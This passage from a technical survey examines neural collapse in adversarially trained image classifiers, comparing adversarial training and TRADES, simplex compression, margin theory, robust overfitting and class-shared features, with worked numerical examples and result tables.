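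The defense had seemed convincing partly because perturbations against it often looked to people like the target class. This is true of many robust networks, but this network had little robustness. Zhang and colleagues add that the defense builds on several older ideas that had failed before, including combining internal features.

Their first evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the permitted radius. Fort discovered the bug, and the table gives the corrected results. The remaining accuracy of 11% to 14% is higher than the near-zero accuracy of an ordinary network, but the experiment does not show how much of it comes from the inner layers rather than the multi-resolution input. The evaluation left out the largest ensembles and the versions with additional adversarial training because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those models.

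## Collapse in adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks also collapse, on both clean and attacked images. Su and colleagues found that the features of clean images form a simplex, and that the features of attacked training images form another that points in the same directions. Cao, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, found that adversarial training shrinks the simplex. Networks with standard training have the same arrangement on clean images but almost no robustness, so the arrangement alone cannot make a network robust. The difference must lie in how far attacks move the features.

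### Two simplices that coincide

Su and colleagues trained networks on attacked images only, using the same architectures, datasets and 400-epoch schedule as for their standardly trained networks. By the end, the networks classified every training image correctly, both clean and under the attack used in training. As the loss on attacked images fell toward zero, the metrics NC1 to NC4 fell on both clean and attacked images. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, but they all come from one team.

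The collapse of the attacked features is partly expected, because adversarial training uses the attacked images as its training set, and the unconstrained features model predicts a simplex for whatever images a network trains on. But that model assumes a fixed list of images, and adversarial training computes new perturbations in every epoch. Over 400 epochs, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 yield 20 million attacked ones. To keep the features of all of them near ten points, the network must keep its features nearly constant in a whole region around each image, or at least in the parts of it that PGD reaches. Collapse on clean images does not limit how the features change around each image in this way.

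Adversarial training does not update the weights on clean images, yet their features collapse as well. Each clean image lies inside the region that the attack searches, so if the highest loss in that region is small, the loss on the clean image is small too. This explains why the network classifies clean images correctly. It does not strictly imply that their features gather at a point, because a low loss only requires a large gap between the logits.

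The clean features clustered more tightly than the attacked ones, which had a higher NC1 throughout. Su and colleagues conclude that clean images lie closer to the corners of the simplex. Adding the same Gaussian noise as in the standard-training experiments did not produce the extra scatter, and the metrics coincided with those for clean images. PGD probably scatters the features because it searches for the point with the highest loss in the region around each image, which tends to be where the feature has moved furthest toward another class. How far the feature moves, and toward which class, differs from image to image.

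### The angle between the simplices

To compare the two simplices, Su and colleagues computed the angle between the clean mean and the attacked mean of each class, and averaged over the classes:

$$\mathrm{Avg}_c\ \arccos\left\langle\frac{\mu_c-\mu_G}{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|},\ \frac{\mu'_c-\mu'_G}{\|\mu'_c-\mu'_G\|}\right\rangle.$$

The primes mark averages over attacked images. Su and colleagues call this measure "simplex similarity", although it is a distance and equals zero when the directions match. Because each simplex is centered on its own global mean, a shift that an attack applies equally to all features does not affect the measure. They therefore also computed the angles between the uncentered means $\mu_c$ and $\mu'_c$, which can reflect such a shift.

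Both angles rose early in training and then gradually fell toward zero. Su and colleagues attribute the rise to changes in the clean features. At first the network classifies few images correctly, attacked or not, and the features form no clear clusters for an attack to disrupt. As clean accuracy improves and clusters emerge, attacks more often move features out of them, so the clean and attacked means separate. Later the network learns to classify the attacked images as well, and the means come together again.

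The rise also suggests that the early errors go to some wrong classes more than others. Suppose a ten-class network has collapsed on clean images, and an attack moves 30% of the cat features to the dog corner and 30% of the dog features to the cat corner. The attacked cat mean is then $0.7\mu_{\text{cat}}+0.3\mu_{\text{dog}}$, which is 24 degrees from the clean one. If the attack instead spread the 30% of cat features equally over the nine other corners, the angle would be zero, because their contributions add up to a vector pointing directly away from the cat corner. The angle therefore depends on which classes the attack favors as well as on how often it succeeds.

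### What the angle leaves out

The angles show that the two simplices have the same orientation. Su and colleagues conclude that they are exactly the same, but the simplices could still differ in size, and the features could scatter around them to different degrees.

Take again a network with ten classes whose clean features lie exactly on the corners, with class means of length 1. An attack moves each feature a fraction $t$ of the way toward another corner, with the targets spread evenly over the nine other classes. The mean of class $i$ becomes

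$$\mu'_i=(1-t)\mu_i+\frac t9\sum_{j\ne i}\mu_j=\left(1-\frac{10t}{9}\right)\mu_i.$$

It keeps its direction for every $t$ below 0.9 but gets shorter. The scatter within classes grows from zero to $\tfrac{80}{81}t^2\Sigma_B$, where $\Sigma_B$ is the between-class covariance of the clean features, and so

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{80\,t^2}{9\,(1-10t/9)^2}.$$

| Share of the way to another corner | Angle between means | Length of attacked means | NC1 on attacked images | Correct under attack |
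| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0° | 0.89 | 0.11 | all |
| 0.3 | 0° | 0.67 | 1.8 | all |
| 0.45 | 0° | 0.50 | 7.2 | all |
| 0.6 | 0° | 0.33 | 28.8 | none |

The two simplices are perfectly aligned even in the last row, where the attack fools the network on every image, so the vanishing angle between them is weak evidence of robustness by itself. The perfect accuracy on attacked training images is much stronger evidence, and the decline of NC1 on those images indicates that their features did not just end up barely short of the decision boundary.

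Adversarial training reduces how far an attack of the same radius moves features, relative to the size of the simplex, by roughly half or more. In the standardly trained networks, the attack moved features from one corner of the simplex to near another, a distance of about 1.49 if the class means have length 1. In an adversarially trained network with perfect accuracy under attack, a feature that starts at its corner moves less than 0.75 toward any other class, because moving farther would take it across the decision boundary.

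### The nearest-class-center rule and smaller radii

NC4 also held on attacked training images, so the nearest-class-center rule assigned them the same classes as the network did. The network classified all of these images correctly, and therefore the rule did too. In a network with standard training, the rule misclassifies attacked images because the attack moves their features to other classes.

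For NC4, Su and colleagues computed the class means from attacked features, but clean means should give nearly the same decisions. Two simplices with the same center and orientation assign every feature to the same class, even if one is smaller, as the attacked simplex is. When the means have equal lengths, the closest mean is the one with the largest inner product with the feature, as in the derivation of NC4, and rescaling all the means by the same factor does not change which one that is.

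The attack targeted the network's output, not the rule. This matters less here than it did for the early layers, because the rule and the output make almost the same decisions in a collapsed last layer. A more important limit is that the result covers only training images and the attack used in training. On test images, the robust networks' accuracy under attack stayed below 40%.

Su and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, and attacked them all at 8/255. As the training radius grew, the attacked features came closer to collapsing to a simplex, with no sign of a sudden change at any radius.

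The networks trained at smaller radii faced stronger attacks in this test than in training. In the example above, suppose an attack at 4/255 moves the features of a network trained at that radius 30% of the way to another corner. If the movement grows in proportion to the radius, an attack at 8/255 moves them 60% of the way and raises NC1 from 1.8 to 28.8. These networks may well have collapsed on images attacked at their training radius and still look uncollapsed at 8/255.

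### Simplex compression

Cao and colleagues found that the simplex shrinks under adversarial training, and that it shrinks more as the perturbation radius grows. They call this simplex compression, report it across a wide range of models and datasets, and support it with a theoretical account.

Shortening the class means by 30% also shrinks every other distance in the simplex by 30%, including the distance $d$ from a class mean to the nearest boundary. Compression might therefore seem to make a network easier to fool.

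But size alone has no effect on robustness, because rescaling all the features leaves $d/L$ unchanged, where $L$ is again the limit on how fast the features change with the pixels. The guaranteed radius grows if $L$ shrinks proportionally more than $d$. Suppose adversarial training halves $d$. The radius then doubles if $L$ falls to a quarter of its former value, but drops to 63% of its former value if $L$ falls by only a fifth.

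Comparing the networks in Su and colleagues' study suggests which of these happens. Relative to the size of the simplex, movement toward other classes under attack fell by at least half. If the simplex also shrank to half its size in the adversarially trained networks, the absolute movement would have fallen to a quarter or less. Compression would then be compatible with robustness because the features' sensitivity to attack shrinks more than the simplex does. This inference combines findings from two teams and holds only if their networks are similar enough.

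A direct test would divide the distance that features move under attack by the distance between class means, in the same networks and at several training radii. This ratio does not change when all features shrink together. The class means should come from clean inputs, because averaging alone can shorten the attacked means. In the earlier example, moving features 30% of the way to other corners shortens the attacked means by a third but leaves the clean simplex unchanged.

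### Margins in a linear classifier

The theory of where adversarial training ends up is most complete for linear classifiers, and there one can compute both the distance between classes and the sensitivity exactly. Let $y=\pm1$ be the label of an input $x$, and let the classifier output the sign of $\langle\theta,x\rangle$. The margin $y\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is positive when the answer is correct. As in the earlier linear approximation of a deep network, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker does the most damage by moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin. The worst margin is therefore

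$$y\langle\theta,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1.$$

An $\ell_2$ attacker instead reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$. The $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ to the boundary is the margin divided by $\|\theta\|_2$.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, asked which classifier gradient descent finds when training against these worst perturbations. They assumed that a linear boundary can separate the two classes and that the loss is $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which behaves much like cross-entropy for large margins. If the perturbation radius is small enough for the attacked data to remain separable, the loss can approach zero but never reach it. The weights then grow without limit, and only their direction converges.

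Against an $\ell_2$ attacker, that direction is the one with the widest $\ell_2$ margin. Standard training approaches the same direction because, for weight vectors of length 1, the attack reduces every margin by $\varepsilon$ and so doesn't change which vector has the widest margin. Adversarial training therefore adds no robustness here in the long run, but it approaches this direction much faster. With an attack radius suited to the number of steps $T$, its error in direction after $T$ steps is of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\log T$ for standard training. If we ignore constants and those logarithmic factors, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 steps of adversarial training and about $10^{43}$ steps of standard training.

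Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the end point itself changes. Training now approaches the direction that solves

$$\max_{\|\theta\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \left(y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1\right),$$

the widest margin after the worst perturbation. Weight vectors of the same $\ell_2$ length can have very different $\ell_1$ norms, so the attack now penalizes some of them more than others.

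In a simple example, each input has 101 values and there are only two training examples, $z$ and $-z$, one from each class. The vector $z$ has one strong value of 0.5 and 100 weak values of 0.05. Standard training gives weights proportional to $z$, so half of the margin comes from the weak values. Adversarial training gives weights proportional to $\max(z_j-\varepsilon,0)$. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.05, the attacker can cancel every weak value, and the weights on those values drop to zero.

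We can treat the output $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ as a feature with a single number. The two examples then form a simplex for two classes, the clean margin is the distance $d$ from each class mean to the boundary, and $\|\theta\|_1$ takes the place of $L$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. With weight vectors of length 1, the values are:

| Training radius | Clean margin | Sensitivity $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary |
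| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (standard training) | 0.71 | 7.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.69 | 6.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0.59 | 3.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The distance between the classes shrinks by 29% from the first row to the last, and more so as the radius grows up to 0.05. Sensitivity falls by 87%, and the classifier can withstand perturbations more than five times as large. The classes move closer together because the classifier stops using values that help on clean data but are easy for an attacker to reverse. If deep networks do something similar, compression is a side effect of discarding fragile information.

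The example also reproduces the alignment of the clean and attacked simplices. At a training radius of 0.1, the class means lie at $\pm0.5$ on clean data and $\pm0.4$ under attack, so they point in the same directions in both cases, but the attacked simplex is smaller.

### Does the theory predict a smaller simplex?

The table compares weight vectors of the same length, but in the theorem the weights keep growing, so the theorem doesn't determine the size of the simplex. Predicting the size requires a further assumption, such as weight decay, and then in the simplest case the result depends on which features one measures.

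Take a network with one input number and two layers, $f(x)=w\,v\,x$, and examples at $x=1$ and $x=-1$. The feature is $vx$. Suppose training minimizes

$$e^{-(1-\varepsilon)wv}+\frac{\lambda}{2}(w^2+v^2).$$

At the minimum, the two weights are equal and

$$v^2=\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\lambda},$$

as long as $1-\varepsilon$ is greater than $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the clean class means have length 2.15 without an attack, 2.80 at a radius of 0.5 and 4.80 at 0.9. The clean simplex expands, because larger weights have to compensate for the margin that the attack takes away. The attacked class means have length $(1-\varepsilon)v$ and shrink from 2.15 to 1.40 and then 0.48. Throughout, the boundary stays at $x=0$ and both examples are a distance of 1 from it, so neither change in size affects robustness.

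Li and colleagues proved that the loss has a single minimum at finite weights when the attack radius is too large for the attacked data to be separable, and that adversarial training amounts to standard training with a penalty on the norm of the weights. For an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the penalty is on the $\ell_1$ norm.

To see how the weights depend on the radius, let one class have examples at 1 and 0.2, and the other at $-1$ and $-0.2$. With a single weight $\theta$ and a radius between 0.2 and 0.6, the attack can always fool the classifier on the two inner examples, and the minimum is at

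$$\theta=\frac{1}{0.8}\,\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-0.2}.$$

The weight falls from 2.43 at a radius of 0.3 to 1.37 at 0.4 and 0.64 at 0.5, and reaches zero at 0.6, because with large weights the errors on the inner examples would add too much to the loss. As the radius grows, the classes move closer together in the output, much as in simplex compression. But the boundary stays at zero, and the classifier is no more robust than before.

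Compression can thus come with a large gain in robustness, as in the example with 101 values, or with no gain. It would be useful to check whether the compressed networks classify all attacked training images correctly. The networks in Su and colleagues' study classified them all correctly, so the penalty that appears on inseparable data could not shrink their simplex. In a network that misclassifies many attacked images, some of the compression could reflect lower confidence.

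### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Lv and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the margin theory to networks with many layers. They proved that the product of the weight matrices in a deep linear network approaches the direction with the widest margin on the unperturbed data. This matches the result for a single linear layer and an $\ell_2$ attacker.

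They also covered nonlinear networks, without requiring that a linear boundary separate the classes, provided the networks are homogeneous. This means that multiplying all the weights by a positive number $a$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $a$:

$$f(x;a\theta)=a^k f(x;\theta).$$

In a network with $k$ layers, no biases, and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, multiplying all the weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network, for example, multiplies its output by eight. This doesn't change the network's decisions, so a meaningful margin has to divide the output by the $k$th power of the weights' norm. Lv and Zhu showed that adversarial training tends to increase this margin on the adversarial examples. In a nonlinear network, maximizing the margin can have several local solutions, so training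 may not reach the widest margin the network could achieve.

The networks that Su and colleagues trained do not meet these conditions, because batch normalization makes the output insensitive to the scale of many of the weights. The theorem is therefore at best an approximate guide to their behavior. The theorem also concerns the output margin, which measures how confidently the network classifies an attacked image. A network with a wide output margin on the perturbations that an attack finds can still misclassify other points within the radius.

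Still, the theory helps explain why attacked features form a simplex. Standard training widens the margins of clean images, and a simplex is the best arrangement for this when the features have limited length but can otherwise go anywhere. Adversarial training widens the margins of attacked images, so the same argument favors a simplex for the attacked features. The theory also suggests why the clean simplex should have the same orientation, since each attacked image comes from a clean image of the same class and the last layer classifies both with the same weights.

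The margin theory explains much less about why features gather at a point. In a linear classifier, the direction of the weights depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. An example ten times as far away can stay there, so the examples in a class may remain widely scattered even at the end of training. But in a fully collapsed network, all images of all classes have the same margin, so a theory of collapse has to explain why the network also pulls in the distant images.

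Equal margins would not imply collapse either. With ten classes, only nine of the 512 directions in ResNet-18's feature space affect which class is predicted. Features can differ along the other 503 and still have the same margin, but collapse requires features of the same class to coincide in those directions too. Weight decay, or something else that favors small features, would have to remove the differences. The margin results don't show whether this happens for clean or attacked images.

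## Robust networks that do not collapse

Adversarially trained networks form a simplex, but networks trained with TRADES can resist attacks without forming one. Su and colleagues trained both kinds and concluded that neural collapse is not necessary for robustness. Even under adversarial training, attacked features form a simplex only on training images. Robust accuracy on test images usually falls as the training features collapse.

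### TRADES without a simplex

Su and colleagues trained VGG11 and ResNet-18 with TRADES for 400 epochs, as in their other experiments. Both the cross-entropy on clean images and the penalty for predictions that change under attack, which together make up the loss, fell toward zero, so the networks had fitted their training data. Yet on clean and attacked images alike, the collapse metrics stayed about ten times as high as under adversarial training. The features did not approach a simplex even long after the terminal phase had begun, so unfinished training does not explain the lack of collapse.

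This held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, and on ImageNette for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. All results come from one team, which used a single value of $\beta$.

TRADES and adversarial training differ in degree on NC1. The metric grows with the square of the scatter, so a tenfold increase means that features scatter about 3.2 times as widely relative to the distance between classes. If adversarial training reached an NC1 of 0.1 on ten classes, TRADES would reach 1, and by the earlier estimate its decision boundaries would still be more than six standard deviations from the class means. A network can therefore keep its classes well apart without collapsing as far as adversarially trained networks do.

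The experiments do not show whether the same networks would have been more or less robust if they had collapsed.

### Robust accuracy of the two methods

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) compared the two methods under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network with 34 layers.

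| Dataset and network | Adversarial training: clean | AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 86.06% | 46.26% | 84.33% | 51.75% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.77% | 42.42% | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 59.83% | 23.94% | 57.61% | 26.88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.82% | 19.50% | 54.74% | 23.60% |

TRADES was more robust in every row, by 3 to 6 percentage points, and slightly less accurate on clean images. Su and colleagues measured collapse in different networks, which were trained for 400 epochs rather than the 100 used here. The table shows that TRADES is a competitive defense, but not that the lack of collapse is the reason.

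The advantage may also depend on when training stops. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) took an adversarially trained network from the epoch at which it did best on the test set. Its robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 57.7%, slightly above the 56.6% reported in the TRADES paper for the same architecture and attack.

Waseda and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the last-layer features of clean and attacked images in their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks. It averaged 0.942 after adversarial training and 0.969 after TRADES, which correspond to angles of about 20 and 14 degrees. A network can be robust without tight clusters if attacks barely move its features, but as with the ratio $d/L$, the movement must be small relative to the distance between classes. A simpler penalty on feature changes raised the cosine to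 0.9985, but the features of different classes were also harder to tell apart, and a ResNet-18 with this kind of penalty reached only 46.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Possible reasons for the missing simplex

Su and colleagues give no mechanism, so any explanation is conjecture.

The unconstrained features model does not explain why networks trained with TRADES fail to collapse, because it predicts that they also collapse. Suppose that every clean and every attacked image has its own free feature, and that only the clean features carry a penalty on their size. Giving each attacked image the same feature as its clean version makes the TRADES penalty zero, its lowest possible value. This leaves the ordinary cross-entropy problem, whose minima are simplices. Whatever prevents collapse must therefore be something the model leaves out, such as the network's shared weights or the course of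 training.

Late in training, the TRADES penalty still pushes attacked features toward the right corner, even though it does not use the true label. Once the network is confident about the clean image, its prediction on that image works almost like a label. Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit leads by 10 on a clean image and by 5 under attack. The penalty is then 0.0064 before multiplication by $\beta$, while the cross-entropy on the attacked image, which adversarial training would use, is 0.0067.

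A conflict between the two parts of the loss seems more plausible. Waseda and colleagues found that their gradients point in opposing directions in many layers of a TRADES network. They attribute this to the penalty working both ways: it pulls the attacked image toward the clean one, but also the clean image toward the attacked one. In the example with two classes, let $m$ and $m'$ be the leads of the correct logit on the clean and attacked images, and $p$ the probability of the correct class on the clean image. The derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is

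$$-(1-p)+\beta\,p(1-p)(m-m').$$

The first term, from the cross-entropy, increases the clean lead, while the second, from the penalty, decreases it. With $\beta=6$ and leads of 10 and 5, the second term is 30 times as large. Since attacks move each image's feature differently, the second term could keep the clean features scattered as well. Adversarial training has no such term because it never uses the clean image. However, the penalty also increases the attacked lead, about 29 times as strongly as it decreases the clean lead, so the conflict between the two terms does not necessarily prevent collapse.

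Batch normalization is another possible explanation. TRADES passes clean and attacked images through the same normalization layers, although their features have different statistics. Adversarial training uses only attacked images. Waseda and colleagues trained variants of TRADES that block the pull on the clean image, normalize clean and attacked images separately, or do both. They did not measure collapse, but comparing NC1 across these variants would test both conjectures.

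*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022) gives a more general reason why real networks do not collapse exactly, which is that the deep layers cannot freely rearrange intermediate features that are still widely scattered. The TRADES penalty might restrict those layers further, but adversarial training also restricts how they respond to attacks, so this does not explain why adversarial training produces a simplex and TRADES does not.

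### Attacked test images

When Su and colleagues attacked test images, the features did not form a simplex, even in adversarially trained networks. They attribute this to the networks' low robust accuracy on test images, which was below 40%. If every attacked feature of a ten-class network lay exactly on a corner of the simplex, with 40% on the correct corner and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, NC1 would still be 72.

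Networks with standard training do not fully collapse on clean test images either, but the team found that robust training leaves test images even further from collapse. So an adversarially trained network's features can form a simplex on the attacked training images while the network still misclassifies most attacked test images.

### Robust overfitting

Part of this gap opens up during training. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Rice and colleagues found it on four datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In these experiments the networks reached the following robust accuracies on test images:

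| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best epoch | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. Smoother schedules led to the same decline from a lower peak. Penalties on the weights and several kinds of data augmentation worked no better on their own than stopping early. Using 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop gave a pre-activation ResNet-18 53.1% robust accuracy, close to its peak of 53.3%. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer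 that adjusts the weights by orthogonalized steps, speeds up early progress but does not eliminate the late decline.

Su and colleagues saw strong robust overfitting in their networks. In adversarial training, then, the features of the training images become more collapsed while robustness on test images gets worse. By contrast, collapse and robustness rose together in the DeepFool experiments with standard training.

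Collapse is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, because TRADES networks overfit in the same way without collapsing. When Rice and colleagues trained networks with TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Both methods fit the attacked training images almost perfectly, which may be enough to cause the decline.

In the final stage of Su and colleagues' 400 epochs, the robust test accuracy of the adversarially trained networks stopped declining and rose again. NC2 also rose, so even this recovery did not come with a better simplex on the test set. The team does not explain the recovery.

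*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the same test images at the most robust epoch and at the end of training. Images that lost their robustness in between were still classified correctly without an attack. The paper's explanation is that the network keeps the useful features but also memorizes noise in the training images, which shrinks the margin on new images.

It would help to check for collapse in networks that avoid robust overfitting. One candidate is BETA-AT, a form of adversarial training that gives the attack and the network separate objectives. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), networks trained with it were about as robust at the end of training as at their best epoch.

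### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) links robust overfitting to features that several classes share. For example, a feature that responds to wheels doesn't distinguish cars from trucks, but it helps rule out the other eight classes of CIFAR-10.

To measure sharing, Wei and colleagues split each class's logit into contributions from single features. Feature $j$ contributes $h_jw_{c,j}$ to the logit of class $c$, where $h_j$ is the $j$-th entry of the image's feature vector and $w_{c,j}$ is the weight that class $c$ gives it. They average each class's list of contributions over its attacked test images, then compute the cosine between the averaged lists of every two classes. The sum of the positive cosines is the class attribution similarity (CAS). With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs,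 so a CAS of 9 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.1.

| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | CAS | Average cosine | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 0.19 | 36.9% |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 | 0.28 | 47.8% |
| End of training | 9.0 | 0.10 | 42.5% |

Sharing also declined on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with $\ell_2$ attacks, and in a vision transformer. At a training radius of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, sharing hardly changed between the best and last epochs. At 16/255, sharing was lower to begin with, and both CAS and robust accuracy fell less from their peaks than at 8/255.

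Wei and colleagues propose that networks first learn both shared and class-specific features, since both reduce a high loss, but that the shared features later start to add to the loss. For example, the label for a training image of a car assigns all the probability to "car", so a wheel feature that also raises the truck logit increases the loss. The network can lower its training loss by relying less on wheels, even though wheels would help it classify new images.

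They illustrate this with a linear classifier for three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. When a feature is present, its value has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With weight $w_1$ on class-specific features, $w_2$ on shared ones and a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, training against an attack of radius $\varepsilon<\mu/2$ gives

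$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\mu-2\varepsilon-\sigma/\sqrt\pi}{\lambda}\right).$$

The extra term $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ arises because the loss compares the correct class with the strongest wrong one, and an unusually large shared feature also strengthens a wrong class. For $\mu=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, the shared features get no weight. Under attack, the correct class then beats any given wrong class with probability 66%. Equal weights would raise this to 71%, because two noisy signals are more reliable than one.

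The example shows how training can discard features that would improve robustness, but it covers only the end point of training at a given radius. The experiments track how sharing rises and falls during training, but they show only that this correlates with robust accuracy.

### Shared features in a simplex

A simplex puts cars as far from trucks as from frogs. Classes can still share features in this arrangement, as long as every pair shares them to the same extent.

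A ten-class network could have one feature for every possible group of $k$ classes, equal to 1 on all images of those classes and 0 on all others. By symmetry, the class means are all equally far apart, so the features form a fully collapsed simplex. If the classifier weights align with the centered class means, the cosine between the contributions of any two classes is $(k-1)/9$, and CAS is $10(k-1)$.

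| Classes sharing each feature | Number of features | CAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 10 |
| 3 | 120 | 20 |
| 4 | 210 | 30 |

CAS could therefore fall from 25.6 to 9.0 even if the arrangement of the class means stayed the same, and a low CAS does not imply collapse.

Uneven sharing is harder to reconcile with a simplex. At the most robust epoch, Wei and colleagues found that some pairs of classes shared much more than others. If cars share more with trucks than with frogs, and nothing else offsets the difference, the car mean lies closer to the truck mean than to the frog mean. As these overlaps fade, the distances should become more equal, which fits the growth of collapse over the same period. However, Wei and colleagues measured sharing on attacked test images, where Su and colleagues found no simplex. Nobody has tracked both CAS and the collapse metrics in the same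 network.

Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to match the predicted probabilities of another network, the teacher, may be another way to obtain robust networks without a simplex. Wei and colleagues found that when they added distillation to adversarial training, sharing hardly declined and robust overfitting was milder. Suppose the teacher gives a car image 90% for car and 5% for truck, and splits the remaining 5% equally among the other eight classes. To match this, the truck logit must be about 2.1 higher than the frog logit. In a collapsed network with equal biases, all wrong classes have the same logit, so a network that matches such a teacher cannot form an exact simplex. Wei and colleagues did not test this prediction.

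### Separation and clustering on test images

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured how the features of test images lie relative to those of training images. Their separation factor is the shortest distance between features of two different classes, and their clustering factor is the largest distance between features of the same class. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ranges across classes under a PGD attack at 8/255 were:

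| Training method | Separation | Clustering | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.9–1.8 | 23.7–25.1 | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 1.5–5.3 | 22.9–24.6 | 49.2% |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 1.5–5.5 | 22.3–23.4 | 51.2% |
| Adversarial feature alignment | 3.3–6.9 | 17.1–19.0 | 57.8% |

Adversarial training and TRADES look almost the same here, although their collapse metrics on training images differed about tenfold in Su and colleagues' networks. The two results are compatible because Park and colleagues trained these networks for only 76 epochs and their factors depend on extreme cases. A single test image that lands near the wrong class can make the clustering factor about as large as the distance between two classes. The standard network had clustering factors above 20 even on clean test images, 92.9% of which it classified correctly.

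Adversarial feature alignment, the team's own method, pulls the features of attacked images toward those of clean images in the same class and away from those of other classes. It produced the tightest classes and reached 52.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38.2% for adversarial training and 40.0% for TRADES. This suggests that clustering attacked features may help, even though a simplex is not necessary. But the method also used extra augmented images and much longer training, so the gain may have other causes.

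Clustering only clean features did not have this effect. Supervised contrastive learning, which similarly pulls together the features of clean images from the same class, had 93.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but 0.02% under AutoAttack.

On CIFAR-100, adversarial feature alignment again produced tighter classes than adversarial training and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 14.6% to 19.0%, but its test features were far from collapsed. Assigning each clean test image to the class of the nearest training feature was correct for only 35.7% of images, compared with 66.1% for the network itself. The two methods would have agreed if the training and test features had both gathered at the class means.

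## Networks built to have a simplex geometry

In ordinary training the simplex is a by-product, but several teams have built it, or a similar arrangement of classes, into the network and then attacked the result. The earliest design discussed here seemed to resist a quarter of the attacks, until a better attack cut its accuracy to almost zero. Some teams report much larger gains for later designs but have not tested them with adaptive attacks.

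### Fixing the geometry in advance

Building the simplex geometry into a network avoids the confounders of the terminal phase of training. Two networks can have the same architecture, data and schedule and differ only in how the last layer arranges the classes, so comparing them is the most direct test of the 2020 claim.

Comparing such a network with an ordinary one may not isolate the effect of the simplex geometry. An ordinary network also approaches a simplex if it trains long enough, so the two may end up with much the same geometry. The designer fixes only the class centers or the classifier weights, and most designs use a new loss to pull the features toward them during training. An apparent gain in robustness could then come from the loss instead of the angles, or from an attack that works poorly with the new loss.

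### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the usual last layer with a set of fixed points. Before training, they choose a center $\mu_c^\star$ for each class. All centers have the same length, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible, so they form a simplex. The loss is half the squared distance from an image's feature to the center of its class:

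$$L_{MMC}(h,y)=\tfrac12\|h-\mu_y^\star\|_2^2.$$

The Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss uses fixed class centers, and the trained network assigns an image to the class with the nearest center.

When the loss reaches zero, all four properties of neural collapse hold: every feature lies on its class center, the centers form a simplex, the classifier uses those same centers, and the network predicts the class whose center is nearest. Pang and colleagues built this end state into their method before neural collapse was named.

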